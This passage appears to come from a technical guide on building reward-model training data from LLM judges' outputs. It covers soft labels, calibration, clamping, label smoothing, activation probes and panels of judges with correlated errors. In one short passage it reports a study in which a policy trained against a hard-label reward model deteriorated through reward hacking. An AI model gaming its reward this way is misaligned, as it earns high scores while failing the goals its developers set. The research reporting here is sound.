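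The size of the gap affects the policy even when the reward model scores the better response higher. Under the objective with penalty λ, the best policy multiplies the reference model's odds of writing A rather than B by exp(*g*/λ). With λ = 0.5, a gap of 0.41 multiplies those odds by 2.25, and a gap of 2.20, which fits a label of 0.90, multiplies them by 81. If every gap is too wide by the same factor, the developer can correct the error by raising λ by that factor. Soft labels therefore matter most when they change some gaps relative to others.

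### What the probability measures

A developer can get a number between 0 and 1 in several ways, and they don't all measure the same thing:

| Source | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Probabilities of the tokens "1" and "2" | How strongly the judge leans toward one answer, given the prompt and any rationale |
| Share of votes over repeated runs | How often the judge's reasoning ends at the same winner |
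| Confidence that the judge writes as a number | The judge's own estimate, which can differ from its token probabilities |
| Difference between two grades | How much better one response is, in points on the scale |
| Difference between two averages over the scale | The same, in finer steps |
| Share of human annotators | How divided people are |

A judge's confidence in a verdict can differ from the share of people who would agree with it. Suppose 60% of readers prefer the shorter of two poems. A judge that is almost certain the shorter one is more popular may give it 0.95, although 0.60 would describe the readers. The reverse can happen with a hard arithmetic problem, where a judge that can't solve it may answer 0.60 when everyone who checked the working would agree.

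Evidence from judges alone is mixed on how closely models' uncertainty follows people's. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) reports that models match people's choice of emotion label better than they match people's uncertainty about it. But in *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), every model answered "hard to say" more often when three annotators split two to one than when they agreed, and more often still when all three gave different answers. Rising with human disagreement is a weaker result than matching its size.

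Vote shares are also imprecise, since ten runs can only give multiples of 0.1. A bias that affects every run can't be detected from the share, and neither can a bias common to several similar judges when their votes are pooled.

If the judge gives grades, the developer has to convert them into a probability. A common formula is σ(*k*Δ), where Δ is the difference between the two responses' grades and *k* is a constant. A one-point difference becomes 0.73 with *k* = 1 and 0.88 with *k* = 2, and the grades alone don't determine which *k* is right. The developer has to fit *k* on pairs with trusted labels or accept an arbitrary scale.

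### Probability-weighted ratings

Graded responses often tie, and the judge's token probabilities can break many of these ties. Instead of keeping the most probable grade, the developer can use the average that Lee and colleagues used for direct judge reward, in which each grade *n* counts in proportion to its probability *p*(*n*):

$$S = \sum_n n \, p(n)$$

In the wine example, both responses got a 4. Suppose the probabilities of a 3, 4 and 5 were 0.10, 0.70 and 0.20 for Response A, and 0.05, 0.60 and 0.35 for Response B. The averages are 4.1 and 4.3, so B is preferred. A soft label can also be computed directly from these probabilities, without choosing a constant. If the two grades are independent, B gets the higher grade 34% of the time, A gets it 16.5% of the time, and they tie otherwise. Counting each tie as half a win gives B a label of 0.59.

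*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su et al., 2025) compared weighted ratings with plain ones. Plain ratings were unstable. Across ten sampled ratings of the same response, even the steadiest judges gave their most common rating only 70% to 80% of the time. Plain ratings were also coarse, which produced many ties. On a five-point scale, Llama 3.3 70B rated the preferred response higher in 50% of pairs and gave both responses the same rating in another 42%. Compared with plain ratings from 1 to 10, average accuracy on pairs was up to 5 percentage points higher with weighted ratings or with the judge's probability of answering "yes" when asked whether a response is good. The baseline broke ties at random, so it already received credit for about half of them.

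*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* reports a similar result, which ties mostly explain. Wang, Zhang and Choi tested four judges on RewardBench and MT-Bench, and averaging over the judge's possible answers was more accurate than taking the most probable one in 92 of 120 comparisons. When GPT-4o graded single responses from 1 to 9 without a rationale, averaging raised its accuracy on RewardBench from 84.0% to 88.0%. Its most probable grades tied on 17% of pairs, and the averages picked the right winner in 72% of those. On pairs without a tie, the two methods were about equally accurate. A finer scale did not reduce ties. When the scale ran to 99, GPT-4o's most probable grades tied on 20% of pairs.

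The averages also came closer than the most probable grades to the share of people who preferred each response. On MT-Bench, where several people judged each pair, GPT-4o's mean squared error against that share fell from 0.145 with the most probable grades to 0.097 with the averages. Some of this improvement is automatic, because the most probable grades can only produce a win, a loss or a tie, while the share can fall in between.

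Weighted ratings don't suit every judge. Girrbach and colleagues found that they worked poorly with Qwen3 14B, whose token probabilities were unreliable, and failed with Prometheus 2, a model trained specifically for judging, because it did not follow the prompt. In *JudgeMoE*, Liu, James and colleagues (2026) also found that using the whole distribution usually beat using the top score, but the best range of scores varied with the judge and dataset. All of these results concern judges only, and none of the three studies shows that training on weighted ratings produces a better reward model.

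### Calibration

A judge is calibrated if, for example, A is better in 80% of the pairs where the judge gives A a probability of 0.8. An overconfident judge produces soft labels that act almost like hard ones. If it gives a probability of 0.95 on pairs where it is right 75% of the time, training pushes the reward gap between the two responses toward 2.94 instead of 1.10.

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, measured calibration for two small judges. Gemini 2.5 Flash supplied ten votes on each of 1,000 pairs, playing a randomly drawn persona for each vote, so the target was a simulated population and not real people. The table shows expected calibration error, the average difference between the predicted probability and the observed frequency, in percentage points:

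| Source of the probability | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Written confidence, no rationale | 11.8 | 18.5 |
| Written confidence after a rationale | 8.7 | 16.9 |
| Share of 10 votes | 14.0 | 21.7 |
| Share of 30 votes | 13.7 | 20.8 |
| Token probabilities | 12.9 | 21.0 |
| Token probabilities after temperature scaling | 8.3 | 15.3 |
| Judge trained to state probabilities | 8.8 | 10.2 |

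Tripling the number of votes barely helped, because extra votes reduce sampling noise but not the judge's overconfidence. Token probabilities were not meaningfully better calibrated than vote shares, but they need only one run.

Temperature scaling divides the judge's log-odds by a constant *T*, which the developer fits on a set of labeled pairs. With *T* = 2, a probability of 0.95 becomes 0.81. The winner stays the same, so the method can't make verdicts more accurate. Because every log-odds shrinks by the same factor, a developer could get nearly the same effect on the policy by raising λ. Temperature scaling may therefore matter less for a reward model than the table suggests. It matters more if the dataset mixes the judge's labels with human ones, because the judge's exaggerated labels would then outweigh the human ones.

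For the last row, Li and colleagues trained the judge to write a probability *p* and rewarded it with 1 − (*p* − *y*)², where *y* is 1 or 0 depending on a single vote. The average reward is highest when *p* equals the true share of votes, so the judge can learn shares from one vote per pair. This training also improved the verdicts. Agreement with the majority rose from 80.7% with token probabilities to 87.1% for Gemma, and from 73.8% to 85.8% for Qwen. The study did not train a reward model on these labels, so their effect on one remains untested.

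### Clamping in Constitutional AI

Bai and colleagues trained a reward model on a judge's probabilities (soft labels), trained policies against it, and compared the result with hard labels. When the judge wrote no rationale, soft labels led to "much better results". The researchers suspect this was because the judge was already fairly well calibrated, which they had checked on a separate set of questions. They give no figures for the difference.

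Rationales made the probabilities less useful by pushing them close to 0 or 1. Wang, Zhang and Choi later measured the same effect. When GPT-4o chose between two responses on RewardBench, the average standard deviation of its answer was 0.065 without a rationale and 0.002 with one. Averaging over the judge's possible answers therefore makes almost no difference when the judge writes a rationale. With this averaging, judges that graded responses did better without a rationale in 30 of 40 comparisons. Small judges that had to name a winner outright still needed a rationale.

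Bai and colleagues clamped the probabilities, replacing any value above an upper limit or below a lower limit with the limit itself. Without clamping, the policies learned to give more extreme responses. Limits of 20% and 80% improved the policies slightly, and limits of 40% and 60% improved them further.

Clamping can't restore the uncertainty that the rationale removed. If nearly every probability is close to 0 or 1, limits of 40% and 60% give nearly every winner a label of 0.60. But clamping changes the relative size of the reward gaps. Suppose one kind of response beats another in 75% of similar pairs. Training on hard labels fits a reward gap of 1.10, while training on clamped labels, which average 0.55, fits a gap of 0.20. If the share is 99%, the gaps are 4.60 and 0.40. With clamping, the near-certain preference therefore gets a gap about twice as large as the moderate one, instead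 of four times as large, which weakens the policy's incentive to go to extremes.

Two other effects could have produced the same improvement. Bai and colleagues used the same reinforcement learning settings in all their runs, so smaller gaps between rewards would have made the penalty for drifting from the initial policy relatively stronger. They also clamped only the harmlessness labels, while the same reward model learned helpfulness from human comparisons, so clamping shifted the balance toward helpfulness. That shift alone might have made the policy less harsh. A developer with different data has little reason to copy the 40% and 60% limits without testing them.

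### Other trained reward models

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, report figures for this comparison, using vote shares instead of a judge's own probabilities. They trained Bradley-Terry reward models on the share of votes for each response and, separately, on the majority winner. People supplied the votes in three datasets, and ten existing reward models supplied them in the fourth, PersonalLLM. The table shows results for reward models based on Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. PPE-P is a benchmark of human preferences. The Brier score is the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities, so lower is better.

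| Training data and model size | RewardBench accuracy, soft / hard | PPE-P accuracy, soft / hard | PPE-P Brier score, soft / hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, 1B | 44.7% / 58.6% | 55.6% / 56.2% | 0.248 / 0.288 |
| HelpSteer2, 1B | 72.2% / 73.5% | 57.3% / 57.4% | 0.241 / 0.241 |
| HelpSteer3, 1B | 69.1% / 64.8% | 59.0% / 59.0% | 0.276 / 0.291 |
| PersonalLLM, 1B | 71.3% / 68.6% | 57.5% / 58.5% | 0.262 / 0.310 |
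| MultiPref, 8B | 72.6% / 69.0% | 60.4% / 59.9% | 0.234 / 0.275 |
| HelpSteer2, 8B | 87.1% / 85.1% | 60.4% / 60.0% | 0.248 / 0.235 |

Neither hard nor soft labels consistently give higher accuracy. Soft labels usually give better probabilities, as one would expect from the loss. Always answering 0.5 would give a Brier score of 0.25. On PPE-P, four of the six hard-label models did worse than that, compared with two of the soft-label models.

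The difference was clearer in policies. Fang and colleagues trained a small policy against 3-billion-parameter reward models trained on MultiPref, and scored its responses with a stronger reward model. The policy trained against the hard-label model soon deteriorated through reward hacking, while the one trained against the soft-label model held up better. The hard-label model had scored higher on RewardBench (75.9% against 71.7%), so benchmark accuracy did not predict which policy would do better. But hard labels also produced wider gaps, and both runs used the same penalty setting, so a stronger penalty might have protected the hard-label run.

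Fang and colleagues also point out that soft labels can't show whether a 60/40 split comes from two nearly identical responses or from two that appeal strongly to different people. A Bradley-Terry model represents both cases as the same small gap in score. The researchers let their reward model predict a variance for each response along with its average score. Votes on pairs can't determine both, because doubling all the scores and standard deviations leaves every predicted vote unchanged, so they added labels that place each response above or below two fixed quality thresholds. Their reward models usually did better, but the threshold labels came from strong outside models, which may account for much of the gain.

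Soft labels can also be the wrong choice when the judgment has a correct answer. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) covers reward models that score individual steps in a solution. The soft label for a step was the share of eight attempted continuations that reached the right answer. After the researchers filtered out unreliable data, hard labels worked substantially better than soft ones. A step is either correct or not, so a share of 5/8 mostly reflects chance and the difficulty of the rest of the problem.

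### Smoothing, margins and weights

A developer who has only hard labels can soften them all by a fixed amount with label smoothing, which replaces every 1 with 1 − α. With α = 0.1, training stops widening the reward gap between two responses once it reaches 2.20. Unlike a judge's probability, α contains no information about the particular pair.

In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tested smoothed labels, which they call "soft labels", on human comparisons. They trained ten reward models on the same data in different orders and measured the strength of each preference by the average gap between the two responses' scores. When they trained a new reward model on only the 10% of pairs with the strongest preferences, its loss quickly fell to zero and it learned superficial patterns. Smoothing kept the loss above zero and improved accuracy on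 held-out pairs. Softer labels can help even on these clear pairs because a hard label can push their scores furthest apart for a trivial reason.

The same researchers tested a margin, which makes the reward model separate clear pairs by more:

$$L = -\log\sigma(r_{\text{winner}} - r_{\text{loser}} - m)$$

Here *m* is larger for stronger preferences. The published formula subtracts *m* outside the logarithm, presumably by mistake, since it would have no effect on training there. A pair with *m* = 2 and a gap of 2 still has a slope of −0.50, the same as it would have without a margin if the reward model scored both responses equally. Margins therefore strengthen the training signal on clear pairs, whereas soft labels weaken it on doubtful ones.

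Margins improved reward model accuracy but did not make policy training stable. Without a penalty for drift, policies trained against the plain and margin-only reward models drifted rapidly and erratically from their starting point. The policy was much steadier when the reward model combined margins with smoothing of suspect labels, probably because of the smoothing. On harmful prompts, GPT-4 Turbo clearly preferred this policy's responses to those of the policy trained the ordinary way, but the advantage on helpfulness was smaller.

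Training can also multiply each pair's loss by the strength of the preference. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) uses this scaled loss for its reward models, citing earlier results in which it beat the plain loss and the loss with a margin. Human annotators provided the strengths, and an AI judge's grades might be less reliable.

### Geometric averaging

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) uses token probabilities from a judge, PaLM 2 Large, averaged over both orders of the responses, but trains policies on these labels without a reward model. On the standard datasets, most of the judge's probabilities were between 0.95 and 1, so soft and hard labels were nearly the same. The researchers therefore built new datasets with more closely matched pairs of responses.

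They compared DPO on hard labels, DPO with the soft cross-entropy loss, and their own method. Geometric averaging multiplies the gap by 2*q* − 1 inside the sigmoid function. A label of 1 leaves the loss unchanged, a label of 0.60 multiplies the gap by 0.2, and a label of 0.5 removes the pair from training. These are the slopes of the various losses, with *s* for the weight in the scaled loss:

| Loss | Slope in the gap *g* | Gap at which training stops |
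|---|---|---|
| Hard label | σ(*g*) − 1 | none |
| Soft or smoothed label | σ(*g*) − *q* | log(*q*/(1 − *q*)) |
| Margin | σ(*g* − *m*) − 1 | none |
| Scaled | *s*(σ(*g*) − 1) | none |
| Geometric averaging | (2*q* − 1)(σ((2*q* − 1)*g*) − 1) | none, unless *q* = 0.5 |

At a gap of 0.41 and a label of 0.60, the soft loss has a slope of zero. Geometric averaging still pushes the gap in the judge's preferred direction, but its slope of −0.10 is a quarter of the hard label's −0.40.

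The table below shows how often the trained policy's response beat one from PaLM 2 Large. Plasma Plan consists of everyday planning tasks.

| Task | Hard labels | Soft cross-entropy | Geometric averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 16.9% | 17.2% | 19.3% |
| Helpful dialogue | 86.2% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Harmless dialogue | 75.4% | 75.0% | 77.7% |
| Plasma Plan | 83.2% | 76.0% | 85.5% |

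Geometric averaging did best on all four tasks, and the ordinary soft loss did worse than hard labels on three of them. PaLM 2 Large both supplied the labels and judged these comparisons, so policies that learned the model's biases may have scored higher.

But on Plasma Plan, the soft loss gave the highest average accuracy at predicting which of two responses the judge would prefer. The policy trained on hard labels classified 94% of pairs correctly when they resembled its training data, but only 62% when the responses came from GPT-4 and 66% when they came from GPT-3.5. The researchers conclude that a model can match the judge's probabilities well and still write worse responses, because at low temperature it writes whatever is most probable, including mediocre responses that were common in the training data.

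This weakness may matter less with a separate reward model, which only has to score responses. If the gaps between its scores are accurate but small, the developer can lower λ to let reinforcement learning move the policy further, without retraining the reward model. The result is a reason to be careful with soft labels in DPO, but it is little evidence against using them to train reward models.

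### What a judge's activations add to its verdict

Even a soft label contains only the information that reaches the judge's final answer. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) looked for better information in the judge's activations, the numbers its layers compute on the way to an answer. Without changing the judge, they trained a probe, a small classifier, to predict human preferences from these activations.

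Their most striking result comes from the adversarial part of the LLMBar benchmark, where the worse response looks better on the surface. The verdicts of 50 judges, averaged over both response orders, matched the human labels only 45.6% of the time, while probes on the same judges reached 84.6%. Always picking the shorter response would score 79.9% on this set, so a probe could do well by learning length alone. After the researchers removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, the probes still reached 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for probes trained on shuffled labels.

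Using the judge's probability as a soft label would not have helped here. The judge tended to be more confident when its verdict was wrong, so its confidence was a worse than random guide to whether the verdict was right. Temperature scaling can't fix this, because it doesn't change which pairs the judge is most confident about.

The advantage shrinks on more ordinary data:

| Benchmark | Verdict, averaged over both orders | Probe |
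|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, adversarial | 45.6% | 84.6% |
| RewardBench 2 | 68.4% | 90.7% |
| MT-Bench | 69.7% | 75.6% |
| Chatbot Arena | 61.6% | 63.1% |
| JudgeBench | 54.5% | 54.8% |
| Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues | 58.2% | 55.5% |

The probe helped most where length alone predicted the human label well. The researchers suggest trying a probe when a classifier that uses only length reaches about 75% accuracy. On two datasets where judges graded single responses against a rubric, probes did no better than the grades. Girrbach and colleagues did find probes useful for single ratings, but mainly with judges whose token probabilities were unreliable, such as Qwen3 14B.

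Mukherjee and Sitaram also used the probe's verdicts as preference labels. They trained small policies with DPO on labels from the judge, the probe or people, then measured how often each policy ranked held-out pairs correctly. On LLMBar, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy scored 46.3% with the judge's labels, 78.7% with the probe's and 82.5% with human ones, but the test had only 80 pairs. On RewardBench 2, policies trained on the probe's labels scored 1 to 3 points higher than those trained on the judge's. The researchers did not train a reward model or evaluate the responses that the policies wrote.

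The method also requires access to the judge's activations, which rules out judges available only through a company's interface, and human labels from the same kind of data. A developer with those labels could instead train the judge on them. With 3,349 labels, a probe on a 24-billion-parameter judge reached 75.3% accuracy, while retraining the whole judge lowered its accuracy from 70.0% to 65.9%. However, the researchers did not tune the retraining, and in a separate comparison a lighter form of fine-tuning beat the probe, 72.4% to 63.4%.

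## Using several judges

A single judge makes the same kinds of mistakes on pair after pair, and keeping its probabilities instead of its verdicts doesn't remove them. A developer can show each pair to a panel of different judges and combine their verdicts. This helps more when the judges make different mistakes.

### Independent and shared errors

Suppose three judges each pick the better response 70% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated. A majority vote is then right 78% of the time, and with nine such judges it is right 90% of the time. Accuracy rises because the other judges usually outvote one that is wrong. If all nine make mistakes on the same response pairs, the vote is still right only 70% of the time and takes nine times as many judgments as using one judge.

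Real panels fall somewhere in between. To find out where, a developer can take pairs with known answers and record a 1 for each pair a judge gets wrong and a 0 for each one it gets right. The correlation between two judges' records is their error correlation. If each of *k* judges has error variance *s*² and the mean correlation between them is φ̄, the variance of their average error is

$$\frac{s^2}{k}\bigl(1+(k-1)\bar\phi\bigr)$$

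For *n* independent judges it would be *s*²/*n*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judges, a formula from survey statistics:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,\bar\phi}$$

With a mean correlation of 0.391 between judges, n judges are equivalent to n/(1 + 0.391(n − 1)) independent ones. Three judges are therefore equivalent to about 1.7 independent judges and nine to about 2.18. However many judges are added, the equivalent number can't exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

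| Mean error correlation | 3 judges | 5 judges | 9 judges | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5 | 9 | none |
| 0.2 | 2.14 | 2.78 | 3.46 | 5 |
| 0.391 | 1.68 | 1.95 | 2.18 | 2.56 |

The formula treats the judges as equally good, so it can't tell a developer whether the panel will beat its best member.

### Nine judges that count as two

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured the correlation of 0.391 on a panel of nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. The main task was language inference rather than preference labeling. Each judge read two sentences and decided whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labeled each of the 1,000 items, and their most common answer counted as correct.

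Kohli repeated the test on two more inference datasets and on 1,000 pairs of responses from RewardBench. He also simulated nine judges that had the same error rates but voted independently, allowing for some items being harder than others.

| Task | Majority vote of nine | Best single judge | Simulated independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference (MNLI) | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Inference (SNLI) | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
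| Choosing the likelier explanation (AlphaNLI) | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Preference pairs (RewardBench) | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On the first dataset, all nine judges were wrong on 51 items. If they had voted independently, we would expect fewer than one such item. Ambiguous items explain only part of this, because the panel was still equivalent to only 2.67 independent judges on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed.

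The RewardBench result, an effective number of 1.99, is the most relevant to preference labels. All nine judges leaned toward the first response. If they saw each pair in the same order, this shared bias would have caused some of their shared errors, and judging each pair in both orders would remove those errors.

Choosing judges from different developers made their errors only slightly less correlated. The correlation was about 0.44 between models from the same developer and 0.39 between models from different ones. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Asking the judges for reasons before the answer raised the mean correlation to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. Human annotators' errors are less correlated, and Kohli estimates that ten annotators count as 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones.

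Kohli also tested alternatives to a simple majority vote. One weights each judge by its accuracy on labeled items. Another, the Dawid-Skene algorithm, estimates each judge's error pattern without using the correct answers. Neither closed more than 11% of the gap between the majority vote and the simulated independent judges. A third method, which gives less weight to judges with correlated errors, closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a simple majority vote on AlphaNLI.

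Kohli concludes that the votes don't contain enough independent information, which is true of the items every judge gets wrong but doesn't fully explain the result. Using only the best judge's votes, which is also a form of weighting, would have closed 41% of the gap on RewardBench and 46% on SNLI. Weighting by accuracy changed little because the judges' accuracies on RewardBench ranged only from 64% to 72%, so their weights were nearly equal. The comparison unfairly favors the best judge, however, because Kohli identified it using the correct answers.

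### Three small judges against one large one

Panels looked better in an earlier study, *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024), which compared a panel of three small models (Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5) with GPT-4. On three question-answering datasets, the judges decided whether an answer matched a reference, and the researchers measured agreement with human annotators using Cohen's κ. They also used the judges' scores to rank chatbots and compared these rankings with those from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on responses.

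| Measure | GPT-4 | Average panel member | Best panel member | Panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, κ | 0.627 | 0.736 | 0.749 | 0.763 |
| TriviaQA, κ | 0.841 | 0.885 | 0.902 | 0.906 |
| HotpotQA, κ | 0.830 | 0.840 | 0.873 | 0.867 |
| Chatbot ranking, Kendall's τ | 0.667 | 0.709 | 0.730 | 0.778 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on every measure and cost seven to eight times less, but the prompt put GPT-4 at a disadvantage. Adding an instruction not to overthink raised GPT-4's κ on Natural Questions from 0.627 to 0.725, close to the small judges' results.

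The two studies are consistent, because both found little advantage over the best member on individual verdicts, and the large gain in Verga and colleagues' study was over GPT-4, which many developers would have chosen by reputation. Kohli instead explains the apparent conflict by saying that Verga and colleagues compared their panel with the average judge, but they compared it with GPT-4 and published results for every member. The best member was Haiku on two datasets, Command R on one and GPT-3.5 on the chatbot ranking, so a panel protects a developer who doesn't know which judge suits the task. A developer with enough labeled pairs to find out has less reason to pay for a panel.

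A panel can also reduce the effect of a judge's bias toward its own family of models. GPT-4 ranked another version of GPT-4 second among the chatbots, while human voters ranked it fourth. This bias matters in preference labeling when a model related to the judge wrote some of the responses.

### Choosing and weighting the members

In *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels*, Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026) tested a panel of seven judges on preference data. The panel was slightly less accurate than its best member on LLMBar (66.9% against 68.2%), RewardBench (96.2% against 96.8%) and Chatbot Arena votes (61.9% against 62.6%), but its probabilities had a lower squared error on LLMBar and RewardBench. A panel may therefore be more useful for producing soft labels than for choosing the better response.

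The researchers then added judges one at a time, keeping each only if it reduced the error on labeled examples by a set amount. On Chatbot Arena votes, the procedure stopped at one judge. On LLMBar, it used 3.5 judges per pair on average and reached 73.3%, mainly by sending different kinds of pairs to different judges. However, it used the benchmark's categories to identify adversarial pairs, and a developer's data won't come with those.

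Judges can also differ in what they look for. In *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) gave ten judges separate rubrics, such as truthfulness, clarity and conciseness, and used their scores to predict an overall rating. The best single judge explained 35% of the variation in the overall ratings, a plain average of all ten explained 50%, and a small neural network trained to combine them explained 58%. A judge that scores only clarity can't be expected to predict overall quality, so it was much easier for a panel to beat a single judge here than in Kohli's test. The overall ratings also came from a language model playing 14 personas, from a child to a professor, rather than from people.

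None of these four studies trained a reward model on the panel's labels.

### Asking the same judge several times

A cheaper alternative is to sample several answers from one judge and average them, which cancels only the variation between runs.

Lee and colleagues used PaLM 2 Large to judge pairs of summaries. For each pair, they sampled 16 rationales with the summaries in each order, 32 in all, and averaged the resulting probabilities. Temperature controls how random the sampling is, and at zero the judge always outputs its most probable next token.

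| Rationales per order | Temperature | Agreement with humans |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 78.0% |
| 16 | 0.3 | 76.2% |
| 16 | 0.5 | 75.1% |
| 16 | 0.7 | 74.0% |
| 16 | 1.0 | 72.8% |

The comparison changes both the number of rationales and the temperature. Lee and colleagues suspect that random sampling produced worse rationales. In the kitten example, a rationale sampled at a temperature of 1.0 wrongly credited Summary 2 with the Giardia detail and favored that summary. Averaging may have partly offset this, but it's impossible to tell without results for a single rationale at each temperature. Agreement was almost the same with four rationales as with 16.

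In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, Lail and Markham (2026) found that averaging eight grades per response raised GPT-5.4's accuracy as a judge to 81.5%, from 71.7% with one grade. They used 1,753 prompts from RewardBench 2, each with one correct response and three worse ones. The judge wrote a short explanation and graded each response from 1 to 10, and it was right only if the correct response had the highest grade with no tie.

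Much of the gain came from a drop in ties, which all counted as errors, from 20.4% of prompts to 4.5%. If each tie were between the correct response and one other, breaking ties at random would bring the two accuracies to about 82% and 84%. A developer who drops tied pairs would therefore get more labels, but they would be only slightly more accurate.

The scoring therefore explains part of the contrast with Lee and colleagues, whose averaged probabilities almost never tie. The judges also differ. A single grade from GPT-5.4 was about equally accurate at every temperature, so random sampling had not lowered accuracy and averaging had no such loss to correct.

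Smaller judges gained more from the eight grades, 14.4 points for GPT-5.4 mini and 19.1 for GPT-5.4 nano. About 70% of the gain came from the first three grades. Eight grades cost only five times as much as one because the provider charges for the prompt once. Lail and Markham, who work at the evaluation company Composo AI, switched off the models' extended reasoning and note that it might provide some of the same benefit.

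The only evidence here from trained reward models is that accuracy fell sharply when Bao and colleagues left out repeated voting. Part of that drop may have come from no longer discarding close pairs.

### What to do when judges disagree

Suppose three judges give probabilities of 0.95, 0.60 and 0.30 that response A is better. A majority vote records A as the winner and discards the disagreement. A soft label keeps it, either as the share of votes for A (0.67) or as the average probability (0.62). The developer can also drop the pair or send it to a person.

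When judges make correlated errors, the majority's share of the vote overstates the chance that the majority is right. On Kohli's first dataset, the nine judges were unanimous on 319 items and right on 290 of them, or 90.9%, so a soft label of 1 would be too high. When any judge disagreed, the majority was right 63.1% of the time. A developer with some labeled pairs can measure how often the majority is right at each vote split and use that rate as the soft label.

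Keeping only the items on which all the judges agreed would raise accuracy from 72.0% to 90.9%, but it would discard two-thirds of the data and still leave 29 wrong labels. Checking for disagreement would not find these errors, because the judges all agreed on them.

Sending only the disputed pairs to people saves money if few pairs are disputed. If a judge's label costs $0.01 and a person's costs $1, using three judges and sending the 20% of pairs they disagree on to a person costs an average of $0.23 per pair, compared with $1 for having a person label every pair. Skywork-Reward-V2 also combines several judges with human checks. People may disagree about the disputed pairs too, so one person's label doesn't necessarily settle them.

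In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) compared averaging, weighting and dropping. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with each method, using the judges' scores directly as the reward. Two judges graded each response from 1 to 5 against a rubric written for the prompt.

The weighted version uses each judge's token probabilities to compute its average grade and variance. A judge's weight is 1/(1 + variance). If one judge puts all its probability on 4 and the other puts half on 2 and half on 4, their average grades are 4 and 3 and their weights are 1 and 0.5. The combined grade is 3.67, while a plain average would be 3.5.

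To drop a disagreement, the researchers replaced the response's reward with the average of the other responses to the same prompt, so the policy learned nothing from it. In the medical experiments they did this when the two grades differed by more than 1.2 points. The table shows policy quality on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations:

| Judges used as the reward | Policy score |
|---|---|
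| None (untrained policy) | 0.257 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.296 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.338 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.339 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, plain average | 0.307 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, disagreements dropped | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini, weighted | 0.330 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini, weighted, disagreements dropped | 0.364 |

Averaging alone produced a policy that performed between those trained with each judge separately, and weighting alone did no better than a single judge. Both pairs of judges beat the best single judge only when the researchers dropped examples the judges disagreed on. GPT-4o mini also graded the benchmark, but the best method still ranked first when a model from another developer regraded the responses.

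The size of the benefit is uncertain. When the researchers varied the threshold on a smaller set of medical prompts, dropping 5% of responses raised the score from 0.314 to 0.330, but dropping 2% lowered it to 0.273. Nothing in the method explains this, so variation between training runs is a likely cause. The researchers also chose the threshold using prompts from the benchmark itself. On difficult science questions, where they trained each policy five times, the difference between the best method (0.412) and the best single judge (0.406) was not significant.

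Dropping disputed pairs is at least as easy when labeling for a reward model, since the developer can label new pairs to replace them. Liu and colleagues warn that dropping them could also remove cases where one judge correctly noticed a safety problem that the other missed.

### When changing the judge barely changes the labels

For some tasks, a second judge adds almost nothing. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) collected 2,400 responses to questions about criminal law in Victoria, Australia. GPT-OSS-120B judged whether each response attempted an answer and, if so, whether it was faithful to the supplied documents, correct and complete. A fixed rule compared responses on these points in that order and produced 1,220 preference pairs. If the documents lacked the answer, the rule ranked a response that declined to answer above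 one that attempted to.

Three other judges then labeled the same responses. Rebuilding the pairs from their labels kept the same winner in 1,119 pairs (91.7%) and reversed it in 15 (1.2%).

Most of this stability comes from the easiest question, which is whether a response attempted an answer. That question decided 957 of the pairs, and the judges agreed on it 99.9% of the time. The published percentages imply that only about 164 of the other 263 pairs, or 62%, kept the same winner. Agreement was weakest on faithfulness, with a κ of 0.38. The 1.2% is therefore a poor guide to ordinary chatbot responses, where judgments are rarely as simple as whether the response gives an answer. Franzone and colleagues did not retrain their models on the other judges' labels.

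### A pool designed to disagree

*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) used many judges to imitate a human workforce, so that researchers could test training methods cheaply. A single GPT-4 prompt already agreed with human annotators 65% of the time, about as often as the annotators agreed with each other (66%), but its labels were much more consistent than people's.

The researchers therefore created 13 simulated annotators by varying the model, the prompt format, the solved examples and the number of pairs per call. They also reversed 25% of the labels at random. If the pool would prefer A with probability *p*, A wins in the recorded labels with probability 0.25 + 0.5*p*. Even if the pool always prefers A, this probability is only 0.75, which corresponds to a gap of 1.10 between the reward model's scores for the two responses. Label smoothing with α = 0.25 has the same average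 effect, but it adds no reversed labels that the reward model could memorize.

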